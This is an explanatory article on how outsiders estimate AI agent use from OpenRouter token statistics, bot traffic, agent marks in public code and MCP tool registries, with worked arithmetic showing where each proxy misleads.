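# Outside signals of how much AI agents are used: API tokens, web traffic and public code

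## What outsiders can see of AI agents at work

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in a loop. The model produces an action, receives the result and produces the next action, until it has finished or needs an answer from a person. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code write and test software this way. Other agents handle customer requests, search the web or operate a browser.

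The companies that run AI models have the best records of how much their systems act as agents, but they publish little from them. Outside researchers therefore rely on proxies, which are quantities they can observe that stand in for one they cannot. They measure the amount of text that passes through services offering many companies' models, the requests that automated programs make to websites, and the changes to public software projects that carry an agent's name. A single small job can leave traces in all three.

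### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer maintains a public library (a package of code that other programs reuse) that reads dates from text files. The library fails on 29 February, so she opens a coding agent in her terminal and tells it to find and fix the bug. This example is invented, but its steps follow the way current tools work.

The agent consists of a model, which runs on a company's servers, and a harness, an ordinary program on her laptop that carries messages to and from the model. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, break the loop into four steps. The harness sends the model the task. It then checks the reply for tool calls, which are structured requests for software to do something, such as search, read a file or run code. It runs those tools, in some cases after asking the user for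 permission. Finally, it adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. In the leap-day case, which is a short job, the model might call tools to list the files, read the one that handles dates, run the tests, look up a page of documentation, change two lines and run the tests again. Bolin (2026), an OpenAI engineer describing the company's own agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user.

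Companies measure the text going in and out in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. The output of a reasoning model, one trained to write intermediate reasoning before it answers, includes that reasoning. Each request in the agent's loop repeats the conversation so far, so the amount of data sent grows with the square of the number of steps, as Bolin acknowledges. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds d more, then n requests send nP + dn(n−1)/2 tokens in all. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 added per step, eight requests send 136,000 input tokens and thirty send 1,170,000. The longer job has fewer than four times as many steps but uses more than eight times as many tokens. Real agents limit this growth by replacing a long history with a summary, and providers save computing power by reusing their work on the repeated part. Even so, the number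 of tasks can't be inferred from a token total alone.

The model company receives the text of every request but may not see a task as a whole. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company cannot reliably group separate requests into sessions of work when they come through its API, the interface through which customers' programs reach its models. It can do so for Claude Code, because it built the harness.

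A routing platform, which passes requests to many companies' models through a single interface, has a record of the job only if the developer sends her requests through it. Bolin explains that users can point Codex at any service that supports the right interface. The best-known published records come from OpenRouter. For *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) used its metadata, which included the time of each request, the model, the number of tokens in and out, and whether the request invoked tool-calling features. They had no access to the text. In such metadata, the leap-day fix would appear as a series of requests with steadily longer prompts, and the metadata wouldn't show that the work involved dates, tests or a bug.

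The documentation page is on someone's website, perhaps behind an infrastructure firm such as Cloudflare, which delivers pages and filters traffic for site owners. The firm sees one request for one page and the self-reported name of the program that made it. Known Agents' *What is Claude-Code?*, an entry in a commercial directory of bots, lists names under which Claude Code appears in website logs. Some begin with "Claude-User" and include the tool's version number.

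Fetching a page for a user is different from AI crawling, which collects pages to train models or build a search index. OpenAI uses GPTBot to gather possible training material, OAI-SearchBot for its search features, and ChatGPT-User to visit pages when a user asks something. Anthropic divides the work similarly among ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* classifies GPTBot as an "AI Crawler" and ChatGPT-User as an "AI Assistant". Crawlers would collect pages even if nobody used agents, whereas requests made for users are more closely related to agent use, though many come from a chatbot looking up a single fact.

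Cloudflare warns in its developer documentation that any program can identify itself by any name, and recommends cryptographic signatures as proof of origin. *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that agents operating a real browser are even harder to tell from human visitors.

After the tests pass, the agent records its change as a commit, an entry in the history of a code repository. The commit stays on the laptop until the agent uploads it to a code host such as GitHub. The agent then opens a pull request there, proposing to merge a set of commits into the project. Other people can usually review the pull request and comment on it. Both commits and pull requests can identify the agent. Claude Code by default adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author, and Robbes and colleagues found other agents through bot accounts, labels and branch names with prefixes such as "codex/". Earlier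 AI tools that completed lines of code inside an editor left almost no such traces, so researchers had to guess at their use from dates.

| Step | Model company | Routing platform, if used | Website's infrastructure firm | Code host | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer types the request | Full text | Metadata | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Agent reads files and runs tests | Tool calls and their results, as text | Token counts, sign of tool use | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
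| Agent fetches documentation | The page's text, inside the next request | A longer prompt | One page request and a self-declared name | Nothing | Nothing |
| Agent commits and uploads the fix | The command | Token counts | Nothing | The commit and any agent mark | The same, if the repository is public |
| Agent opens a pull request | The command and description | Token counts | Nothing | The proposal, its branch and the comments | The same, if the repository is public |

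A public repository shows an agent's finished work but, as Robbes and colleagues point out, usually not the original instruction. The main exception is when a developer assigns an agent to a public issue (a posted bug report or request), because the issue's text then serves as the prompt. Codex adds a link to a detailed record of its work to some pull requests, but the record is not public and requires logging in to OpenAI's servers.

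### People, work and autonomy

Reports on agents often conflate three quantities: how many people use them, how much work the agents do, and how much autonomy they have, meaning how far they act without a person approving or steering their steps.

Ten developers who each give an agent one small bug a day and approve every action it proposes will produce ten pull requests, the same number as one developer who hands over ten bugs in the evening and looks at the results the next morning. The amount of work is about the same, but the first case has ten times as many users, and nearly all the autonomous work happens in the second.

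In practice, the number of users is a poor measure of how much work AI agents do. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, but someone who uses it that much counts the same in a user total as someone who tried it once.

You can't tell from a product's name how autonomously it is being used. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agents hosted at MIT, gives Claude Code a range of autonomy levels from L1 to L4. In planning mode, it behaves much like a simple chatbot. With automatic approval switched on, it can take many steps with different tools before anyone checks them. Anthropic treats autonomy as a feature of a particular deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product together. The model may stop to ask a question, the user may interrupt, and the product's settings determine which actions need the user's approval.

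The leap-day fix shows why this is a problem for an outside observer. If an agent makes the fix once with the developer approving each command and once with approvals off, the two runs can send the same tokens, fetch the same page and end in the same commit with the same co-author line. The times between requests may differ, but a twenty-second gap could mean either that a person was reading a proposed command or that a test suite was running.

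Outsiders can't see whether developers approve each command an agent runs, yet this matters most to someone watching for a drift toward autonomy. A developer who approves each command can stop a destructive one before it runs. With approvals off, she may find out afterwards. Use could rise tenfold without any such drift if the new users check every step. Conversely, users could gradually stop checking while their number and the amount of work they do stay the same. In a 2025 paper that Anthropic cites, Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with autonomy and that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Measuring autonomy can be useful even to people who reject that conclusion.

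Approvals are an imperfect measure of oversight. Anthropic argues that oversight depends on whether a person is in a position to intervene when it matters. A developer who repeatedly clicks "yes" without reading is not in that position, but one who watches an agent closely may well be, even without approving each step.

Robbes and colleagues note that certain configuration files in public repositories record which actions an agent may take alone and which need approval, and they suggest comparing repositories on that basis. According to Anthropic's settings guide for Claude Code, a team can store shared permissions in the repository, while an individual can keep personal settings outside it and can change the permission mode for a single session when starting the tool. The shared files are therefore thin evidence, because they record the team's default and the session that produced a given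 commit may have run under different settings.

### What "without the company's data" means

Outsiders can collect all of these signals without access to a model company's usage records. A routing platform has its own logs, an infrastructure firm sees the traffic that reaches its customers' sites, and anyone can search public code. The signals are therefore a useful check on what model companies choose to report about themselves.

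These outside signals still depend on other people's choices. OpenRouter and Cloudflare decide whether to publish their data, in what detail and for how long. AI companies decide whether their fetching programs use a recognisable name. The marks in public code exist largely because toolmakers switched them on. Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the models behind it, so it can change what outsiders count without changing which usage figures it publishes.

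In 2026, a change to Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, made it list Copilot, the company's AI assistant, as co-author of users' commits by default. TechSpot reported that the line appeared even for programmers who had disabled the AI features. A Microsoft engineer blamed a bug. Windows Central reported that the setting was off by default again, and TechRadar dated the reversal to version 1.119 of the editor. While the default was on, a researcher counting commits with Copilot's name would have recorded a rise in agent activity that did not reflect any change in how people worked.

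Undercounting is easier to cause and harder to notice than overcounting. In *Co-author added without consent and can't be turned off!?*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's user forum, a customer objected to the co-author line, and a reply included directions to the switch that removes it. Claude Code users can also remove the mark with one setting. Robbes and colleagues also found instruction files with rules against an agent ever signing its commits.

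### Five questions for every count

Suppose a reader sees a headline that agents opened one in ten pull requests last month. The reader needs answers to five questions before relying on that figure or any of the published counts.

1. What is in the numerator? It might hold every pull request that an agent opened, or only those that a project accepted. An agent that merely commented on a person's proposal may or may not be there. With tokens the choice is between counting text, requests and tasks, and the arithmetic above shows how far apart those can drift.

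2. What is in the denominator? "All pull requests" may include those from older bots that update software dependencies automatically and involve no language model. A sample of popular projects and the whole of GitHub can also give different shares for the same month, and a share can rise because people did less, with agents doing no more than before.

3. What can the source not see? This is a matter of coverage, the part of all relevant activity that reaches the data. Private repositories are outside any public count. So is the developer who lets an agent write the fix and then commits it under her own name.

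4. How does the count recognise an agent? Every rule errs in both directions. A search for co-author lines misses unsigned work. A search for file names can catch the innocent: the coding agent Aider often takes its instructions from a file called CONVENTIONS.md, and Robbes and colleagues warn that many projects use the same name for a style guide addressed to people.

5. Who publishes the figure, and what do they sell? OpenRouter sells access to models, and its staff wrote *State of AI* together with people at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots. Either firm may count with care, but outsiders without its logs cannot recompute the result, whereas another team can rerun a search of public repositories and see whether it gets the same answer.

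## OpenRouter's count of tokens sent to reasoning models

OpenRouter's customers can use models from many companies without opening an account with each one. A customer buys credits, receives an API key (a code that identifies her program with every request) and names the model she wants. In September 2026 OpenRouter advertised more than 500 models from over 80 providers. Its logs therefore cover the use of models from competing companies.

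*State of AI*, the December 2025 study of more than 100 trillion tokens, draws on those logs. Aubakirova and colleagues had only metadata, covering billions of requests. Their main analyses run from 3 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. They added up prompt tokens (the input) and completion tokens (the output) for each week. They identified what people used the models for with a classifier that OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of requests and that reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. OpenRouter gives a discount to customers who agree to this, so the topic figures may underrepresent companies that keep their prompts private. Topic labels are consistent only from May 2025.

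Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), where two of the study's five authors worked, owned a stake in OpenRouter. In June 2025 OpenRouter (2025) announced $40 million of funding, led by a16z and Menlo Ventures. Midha (2025), in *Investing in OpenRouter*, welcomed the deal on a16z's behalf and described a friendship with OpenRouter's cofounder Alex Atallah dating from their undergraduate years. Midha and Atallah are both authors of the study. The payments company Stripe has since agreed to buy OpenRouter, as Casado (2026) announced for a16z in *OpenRouter & Stripe*. The price was $7.5 billion, according to DoNews' *OpenRouter*, a page of headlines on a Chinese technology site.

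Both firms stood to gain from signs that AI use was growing and becoming more valuable, which is a good reason to check the paper's interpretation of the token totals. This incentive casts little doubt on the totals themselves, which OpenRouter needs for its own billing.

### What "more than half" refers to

At the start of 2025, reasoning models handled almost none of OpenRouter's tokens. By November they handled more than half. Aubakirova and colleagues calculated the share this way:

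reasoning-model share = (prompt + completion tokens in requests to reasoning models) ÷ (prompt + completion tokens in all requests)

They note in a caption that this is not the share of reasoning tokens, those spent on the reasoning itself. The two shares can differ widely. In the leap-day bug fix, eight requests sent 136,000 input tokens. If the model wrote 400 tokens each time, the total was 139,200. If the developer picked a reasoning model, all of these tokens count towards the reasoning-model share, including every repeated copy of her source file. But any reasoning tokens are among the 3,200 output tokens, so they make up at most 2.3% of the total.

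The study's own averages put a ceiling on reasoning tokens for the whole platform. By late 2025 the average request had just over 6,000 prompt tokens and about 400 completion tokens. Even if completions had consisted of nothing but reasoning, its share of all tokens would have been

400 ÷ (6,000 + 400) = 6.25%.

Averages are enough for this calculation because the number of requests, which would convert them to totals, cancels out. Elsewhere the study gives an average of just over 5,400 tokens for prompt and completion together, which doesn't quite fit with the other figures and would raise the ceiling to 7.4%.

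The true share was lower, since completions also contain answers and tool calls, and many came from models that don't reason. It probably wasn't tiny, though, because completions had grown from about 150 tokens to 400, and the study attributes the increase mostly to reasoning. If more than half of the extra 250 tokens were reasoning, reasoning tokens made up at least 2% of the total.

OpenRouter has since measured output's share of tokens. *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that in September 2026 output, including reasoning, made up about 1% of tokens on the API keys OpenRouter labels agentic and about 12% on those it labels human. The agentic keys used about seven times as many tokens as the human keys, so output across the two groups was roughly (7 × 1% + 12%) ÷ 8, or 2.4%, of tokens. The share is low because just under 90% of agentic tokens were cached, meaning they were repeated input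 that the provider had already processed.

Output tokens make up a larger share of the cost than of the token count. In OpenRouter's example, Claude Sonnet 5 costs $10 per million output tokens, $2 per million new input tokens and 20 cents per million cached ones. A million typical agentic tokens cost about 51 cents. The 10,000 output tokens among them are 1% of the total but cost 10 cents, about a fifth of the bill.

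### How the share can rise while people work as before

A company might use a program to summarise customer emails all year. In March the program calls a model that answers directly. In August the model's maker releases a successor that reasons, and an engineer switches to it by changing one line of configuration. All of the company's tokens now go to a reasoning model, although the emails and summaries are the same as before. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that new releases, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, drove part of the rise.

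Many models of that year could also work with or without reasoning. Google let developers set the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used extended reasoning only when a request turned it on. Counting by model puts all of such a model's tokens in one category, reasoning or non-reasoning. If the model handles 20% of a platform's tokens and users turn reasoning on for a quarter of them, it should add 5 percentage points to the reasoning share, but the count will add either 20 or zero.

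Aubakirova and colleagues don't explain how they classified these models. Their five largest reasoning models include Gemini 2.5 Flash but no Claude model, even though Anthropic's models accounted for more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period. The researchers may therefore have treated the two families differently.

Free access can also change reasoning models' share of tokens. The most used reasoning model at the end of the study was Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which offered its models for free for a time. The study excludes free launch access from its ranking of reasoning models but mentions no such exclusion for the overall share. Programming had often made up more than 80% of xAI's tokens until late November, when some consumer apps began offering an xAI model for free. Roleplay and academic topics then grew noticeably, probably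 because many people who weren't developers had started using it.

A more extreme case came in August 2026, when an unnamed company released a free model under the name Ox Alpha. It processed 11.6 trillion tokens in its first three days, according to DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026). OpenRouter's total for that week was 93.4 trillion, so whether an analyst classed this one model as a reasoning model would have changed reasoning models' share of the week's tokens by 12 percentage points.

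Long prompts also distort the reasoning-model share, because the study weights requests by their tokens. Programming requests routinely had more than 20,000 input tokens. If 20 of 100 requests are coding requests of 20,000 tokens each to reasoning models, and the other 80 average 2,500 tokens and go to ordinary models, then reasoning models receive 20% of the requests but 67% of the tokens. The overall average in this example is 6,000 tokens, about the same as on OpenRouter in late 2025. Programming grew from about 11% of OpenRouter's tokens to more than half during 2025, so part of the rise in the reasoning-model share may come from programmers and their long prompts.

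### Does the share show what users want?

Aubakirova and colleagues argue that demand also drove the rise, because users increasingly prefer models that can keep track of a task, follow several steps of logic and support agents. They call the share "a leading indicator of how users want to interact with AI systems".

OpenRouter is a good place to look for a preference for reasoning models because its customers choose from hundreds of models, many of them cheap, and can switch by entering a different model name. Chatbot users usually get whatever model the company has chosen. Reasoning also costs extra, because customers pay for the additional output. Half the volume still moved to reasoning models within a year, so many customers must at least have found them worth the money.

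But the reasoning models of 2025 were also newer and often better at coding, so a customer who wanted the best coding model would have ended up with a reasoning model whether or not she cared about reasoning. A better test would measure, for each model with optional reasoning, how often customers turn reasoning on. If that proportion rose over several months while the price stayed constant, it would be fairly direct evidence of demand for reasoning.

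The link between reasoning and agents is even weaker, because people can ask a reasoning model a single question or run an agent on a model that does not reason. In early 2025, gpt-4o-mini, which does not reason, was one of a few models that together handled most of OpenRouter's tool-enabled tokens. DeepSeek R1 ranked among the top reasoning models until a few weeks before the study ended, but roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of the tokens sent to DeepSeek's models.

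OpenRouter's later figures allow a rough comparison with agent use. Each month the company scores every API key on signals such as how often it calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly it sends requests, then labels the key human, mixed or agentic. Agentic keys accounted for 8% of tokens in October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026). The study put reasoning models' share of tokens at more than half within weeks of that date.

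The 8% probably understates agentic use, because mixed keys include some agents' work. The scoring will also misclassify some keys. Even so, 8% is so far below half that "over half of tokens went to reasoning models" should not be taken to mean that agents produced over half of the tokens.

### How much of the market OpenRouter sees

Aubakirova and colleagues call OpenRouter's traffic "a representative cross-section" in their introduction but, more defensibly, "only a partial view" in their limitations section.

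The platform's users are unusual. About 83% of tokens in the study were in English, although more than half of usage came from outside the United States. Roleplay accounted for over half of the tokens that went to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The apps that OpenRouter features on its home page are mostly agents and coding tools. Its customers probably include many independent developers, start-ups and makers of apps that offer a choice of models, but few large companies with a single supplier.

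These customers also respond quickly to price, and can change suppliers faster than a bank with an annual contract can. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of weekly tokens over the study's year. From March 2026 they grew to more than half of OpenRouter's usage, Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* for the research firm Sacra.

A great deal of AI use never reaches OpenRouter. The company cautions on its *LLM Rankings* page that its figures don't describe the whole market or the use of model companies' own APIs. Companies with an OpenAI contract send their requests directly to OpenAI, Claude Code subscribers send theirs directly to Anthropic, and people who run open-weight models on their own machines process theirs locally. Small models are the ones people most often host themselves, so Aubakirova and colleagues warn that total use of small models may have grown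 even while their share on OpenRouter fell.

These gaps could make the reasoning-model share too high or too low. Counting subscribers to coding agents would raise the share, since they probably use reasoning models heavily. Counting bulk jobs on small self-hosted models, such as sorting millions of messages, would probably lower it.

OpenRouter handled far fewer tokens than OpenAI's API in late 2025. In the post that announced the study, Aubakirova and colleagues reported that OpenRouter had processed more than 1 trillion tokens a day in the last week of November. OpenAI's API had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October. At that rate, it would process the study's 100 trillion tokens in about twelve days.

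If OpenRouter and OpenAI's API had been the entire market, OpenRouter would have handled 1 ÷ (1 + 8.6), or about 10%, of the tokens. Some requests are in both totals because OpenRouter passes them on to OpenAI, and removing this overlap could raise the share to 12% at most. OpenRouter's real share was well below that, because Google, Anthropic and many others also sell API access, and the 8.6 trillion doesn't include ChatGPT.

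Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer and a co-author of the study, has estimated that the platform handles about 1% of the world's inference (running AI models to produce output). The estimate appears in *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), which gives OpenRouter's volume as 28 trillion tokens a week. Together, these figures would imply a world total of 2.8 quadrillion tokens a week. But by DoNews' count, the platform had just processed more than three times its reported volume in a week, so the 1% estimate may date from an earlier month. The available figures narrow OpenRouter's share only to somewhere between roughly 1% and 10%.

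OpenRouter's low coverage matters because its customers chose to use it, so their requests are not a random sample. If they were, even 1% of the world's requests would give a very accurate average. Suppose OpenRouter saw 10% of all tokens and half of those went to reasoning models. The share for the whole market could be anywhere from 5%, if nobody elsewhere used reasoning models, to 95%, if everybody else used only them. Both extremes are absurd, but ruling them out requires information about the other 90%.

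### The measure in 2026

Nearly every leading model now reasons, so the share of tokens sent to reasoning models has little room to grow. It could at most double from just over 50%. EconoTimes reports that agentic keys went from 8% of OpenRouter's tokens in October 2025 to 76% in October 2026. The reasoning-model share could not have grown that much even if it had tracked agent use perfectly.

The count still dates the changeover to reasoning models on OpenRouter, a large platform, to 2025. A fall in the count would mean that customers were going back to models without reasoning, perhaps to save money or time. The number of reasoning tokens a given model produces per request would be more useful for tracking future changes, because it rises when users ask for more thorough reasoning and doesn't depend on how anyone classifies the model.

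Outsiders can rebuild part of the count. OpenRouter's *Data API* gives anyone with a key the daily token totals of the 50 most used public models, plus a combined total for the rest. Some models let users switch reasoning on or off. A researcher could count these first as reasoning models, then as non-reasoning models, and publish both results. The researcher could also leave out the free versions of models, two of which were among the ten most used in early September 2026. But a model's total still wouldn't show whether its users had reasoning switched on.

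OpenRouter processed 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, 37% more than in September and nearly 25 times as many as in January. That is about 25 trillion a day, up from a little over 1 trillion when the study came out.

Spending has grown much more slowly than token use. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, while spending rose 7.6-fold, as the average price per token fell by 83%. In the latest four weeks, paid tokens rose 39% from the previous four, while spending was flat.

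Neither series counts tasks, and when prices fall, the spending figures can hide real growth in use. But free models distort the spending figures less than the reasoning-model share, because a model that its maker gives away, as Ox Alpha's did, adds trillions of tokens and no revenue.

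## OpenRouter's count of tokens in requests that call a tool

An agent needs tool calls to list files, run tests or send an email, so a tool call is better evidence of an agent than the choice of a reasoning model. Aubakirova and colleagues therefore also added up the tokens in requests that ended with a tool call.

### How the count works

A developer who wants a model to use tools includes a list of them in her request, with each tool's name and the inputs it takes. The model then responds with either text or a tool call. If it calls a tool, the result reaches OpenRouter in a new request.

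Every reply comes with a finish reason, a label for why the model stopped writing. Model companies use different labels, and OpenRouter's *API Reference* gives the five standard ones that replace them: the model called a tool, came to a natural stop, reached its length limit, triggered a content filter or hit an error. The study's measure is

tool-call share = (prompt + completion tokens in requests that ended in a tool call) ÷ (prompt + completion tokens in all requests)

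In the leap-day bug fix, the request in which the model asks to read the date file counts in full, including the conversation so far. The last request, in which the model reports that the tests pass, doesn't count because it ends with a natural stop. A task of n requests therefore usually adds the tokens from n − 1 of them to the numerator. This omits little of a long task, but it omits the longer of the two requests in a task with one lookup and one answer.

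OpenRouter also records whether a request offered the model any tools, but the study leaves out this data because it begins only in September 2025. Counting tokens in requests that offer a tool can give a much higher total than counting tokens in requests that call one. For example, if a chat app attaches a search tool to every message but the model uses it for only one in ten, the first count includes all of the app's tokens.

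A finish reason records only that the model asked for a tool. The user may then refuse permission, or the tool may crash, so the measure cannot show that a call succeeded, although Aubakirova and colleagues describe it as reflecting successful tool calls. Failures can even raise the count, because an agent often retries after an error.

### What rose in 2025

The tool-call share rose through 2025, but the study's text gives no figure for it. In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, cites the study for a share of about 15% of tokens by late 2025. Reasoning models accounted for more than half of all tokens at the time, so most of their tokens were in requests that did not end in a tool call.

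The rise included a spike in May, which Aubakirova and colleagues, in the web edition of the study, attribute largely to "one sizable account". The starting level is uncertain. OpenRouter (2025) announced its standard finish reasons on 23 January, nearly twelve weeks after the study's main period begins, and Aubakirova and colleagues don't explain how they treated earlier requests. If some tool calls from those weeks had other labels, part of the early growth came from better record-keeping.

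In early 2025, gpt-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models together handled most of the tool-related tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained share quickly from the end of September, and xAI's Grok Code Fast and the Chinese model GLM 4.5 also became noticeable. This ranking comes from a chart whose title refers to tools provided, while the tool-call share counts requests that called a tool. According to the study, OpenRouter did not record provided tools until September, so it is unclear what the ranking measures for earlier months.

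Aubakirova and colleagues treat longer prompts as another sign of agent use. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000. They write that this growth happened over the past year, but their chart's caption gives early 2024 as the starting point. Most of the growth came from programming requests, while prompts in other categories stayed fairly short.

You can't tell from a prompt's length whether it came from an agent or a person, because both can produce long prompts. A lawyer, for example, might paste in a 30,000-token contract and ask one question about it.

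Programming's share of tokens also rose, from roughly 11% in early 2025 to more than 50% in late November. The first figure predates consistent topic labels, and the labels may overstate programming's share. A coding agent typically starts every prompt with the same standing instructions, which can fill the short opening that OpenRouter's classifier reads. The classifier may therefore have labelled a request as programming even when the user asked the agent to do something else, such as sort photos.

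### From tokens to requests and tasks

Suppose a small platform handles 100 tasks in a day. Ninety-nine are chats, each a single request of 1,000 tokens. The other is an agent task of 20 requests. Its prompts grow by 1,000 tokens per request, from 6,000 to 25,000, and the model writes 200 tokens in response to each. The first 19 requests end in a tool call, and the last ends in an answer.

| | Tasks | Requests | Tokens |
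|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 99 | 99 | 99,000 |
| Agent, requests ending in a tool call | 1 | 19 | 288,800 |
| Agent, final answer | (same task) | 1 | 25,200 |
| Total | 100 | 119 | 413,000 |

Tool-call requests make up about 70% of the tokens and 16% of the requests, and they all come from 1% of the tasks. The single agent task also raises the average request size from 1,000 tokens to almost 3,500, though the chats haven't changed. The median request is still a 1,000-token chat.

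The agent's design can also change these figures. If its maker added 6,000 tokens of standing instructions to every prompt, the tool-call share would rise from 70% to 76%, even though the number of tasks, requests and tool calls hadn't changed.

Aubakirova and colleagues conclude from their trends that the median request is now "part of a structured, agent-like loop". For that to be true, at least half of all requests must belong to such loops. If T is the tool-call share of tokens, and the average tool-call request is r times as long as the average other request, then

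tool-call share of requests = T ÷ (T + r(1 − T)).

If tool-call requests account for 15% of tokens (T) and are as long as other requests on average (r = 1), they are also 15% of all requests. If they are three times as long, they are under 6% of requests. They could make up half of requests only if they were less than a fifth as long as the others, which is very unlikely when agents resend their history at every step.

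The final answers are also part of the loops. At the extreme, where every loop has one tool call and one answer, counting them doubles the share of requests from 15% to 30%, which is still well below half.

The programming figures support the same conclusion. Aubakirova and colleagues report that programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones. At that length, programming's half of the tokens comes from only 20% to 25% of requests. Even if every programming request had been part of a loop, at least a third of all other requests would also have had to be part of one.

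The claim about the median request was therefore probably wrong when the study came out, unless the tool-call count left out a great deal of agent work. It may be right by now. API keys that OpenRouter labels agentic accounted for 76% of tokens in October 2026. By the same formula, they also accounted for more than half of requests if their average request was less than about 3.2 times as long as that of other keys.

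### Tool use that the count misses

Some tools run on the model company's servers. For example, when a user asks about yesterday's election, the model can search the web, read the results and write an answer within a single request. The developer's program has nothing to run, so the finish reason can be a natural stop even if the model used tools several times. OpenRouter's API has a separate field for such searches, but the study's measure uses only the finish reason. As companies offer more of these tools, the tool-call share could fall even while agents do more.

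Other agents have the model write its commands as ordinary text. The agent's instructions might tell the model to request a file by putting the file's name between two tags, and the harness then looks for those tags in the reply. OpenRouter sees only a text reply that came to a natural stop.

Cline, an open-source coding agent, worked this way for a long time. Its developers began to add structured tool calls in late 2025. Aider has the model write its edits as marked blocks of text. These choices affect the total because a single coding agent can be a very large customer. Cline was fourth among the apps on OpenRouter's public list in September 2026. When such an agent switches to structured tool calls, the tool-call share jumps even if people use the agent as before. A researcher who sees a sudden rise should therefore check the release notes of the biggest agents.

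When a provider has no interface for tools, OpenRouter rewrites the structured list of tools as a text template, and the model replies with an ordinary message.

Providers can also label a tool call wrongly. *The finish_reason is 'stop' instead of 'tool_calls' in OpenAI-compatible endpoint*, a post by Long_Peng on Google's developer forum, reported that tool calls came back with the label for a natural stop. Google's reply asked for more details, so the post shows how the count could miss tool calls but not how many it missed. The count probably also misses tool calls that are cut off when a model hits its length limit.

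### Tool calls without an agent

When a customer asks a shop's chatbot where her parcel is, the model calls a tracking tool and passes on the answer. Few people would call this an agent working through a task, but the tool call produces the same finish reason as the tenth step of a long debugging session.

Developers also use tool calls to get data in a fixed format. A company that wants the date, amount and supplier from each of its invoices can describe a tool that takes those three items and force the model to call it. The tool doesn't have to exist, because the company's program just copies the three items into a database. Processing 100,000 invoices this way produces as many tool-call requests, even though the model never chooses an action or reads a result.

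OpenRouter's API also has a separate option for formatted output, and a reply produced that way normally ends with a natural stop. Two companies could process the same invoices with the same model, one using a tool call and the other using this option, and normally only the first would add to the tool-call share.

The errors go in both directions and nobody outside OpenRouter can measure them, so 15% should not be treated as either a minimum or a maximum for agents' share of tokens. It would be better to count chains of three or more tool calls in a row within one conversation. This would exclude the parcel and the invoices but keep nearly all serious agent work. OpenRouter could produce such a count from the times, keys and finish reasons it already stores.

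### Reading and acting

The leap-day agent read a file and changed two lines, and both steps ended in a tool call. The study's metadata can't distinguish reads from edits. That distinction matters to anyone concerned about what agents do unsupervised, because a bad read usually wastes time, while a bad edit can delete someone's work.

Stein studied the tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to tools. A developer publishes an MCP server, a small program that offers one or more tools, and other people add it to their agents. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. He then removed duplicates, servers that nobody had starred, and entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools.

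Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file, a bank balance or the position of a drone. Fourteen people with graduate degrees in machine learning classified samples without seeing the model's labels, and their labels matched the model's 81% of the time.

Only 36% of the published tools were action tools. Stein estimated how much people used each tool from monthly downloads on NPM and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. Weighted by downloads, the share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Programs that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer accounted for most of the change.

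The rise is too large to dismiss as classification error, but the download weights are weak evidence of use. Stein matched only 3,854 servers to download figures and states that a download is an installation, not a tool call. An installed server may sit unused, and an agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine every morning may download the same server each time. People who connect to a server hosted elsewhere don't appear in the download figures.

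Stein also had to assume that each installation of a server counts as one use of every tool on it. Suppose ten developers each install a server with one search tool, which is a perception tool, and an eleventh installs a browser server with 20 action tools. The calculation gives 10 uses of perception tools and 20 of action tools, so action tools have a 67% share, although only one of the eleven installations included any. Browser servers tend to offer many separate actions, such as clicking, typing and scrolling, so their growing popularity may have raised the calculated share of action tools by more than the actual share.

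The data also doesn't include a full history for each server. Stein recorded the tools of older servers in October 2025 and those of newer ones in February 2026. If a server offered only reading tools at first and gained editing tools later, its early downloads count towards both. This would overstate the early action share, so the true rise could have been steeper.

The action category is broad. Stein's scheme, adapted from one by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, counts running code as an action. The leap-day agent made six tool calls before the commit. Three of them (the edit and the two test runs) count as actions, but only the edit changed the library. With a browser tool, a click may open the next page of search results or confirm a purchase. Stein acknowledges that the method can't show what people do with such general tools.

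Counts of more specific tools are easier to interpret. The number of public MCP servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This is good evidence that developers wanted agents to be able to spend money, but it doesn't show how much agents spent.

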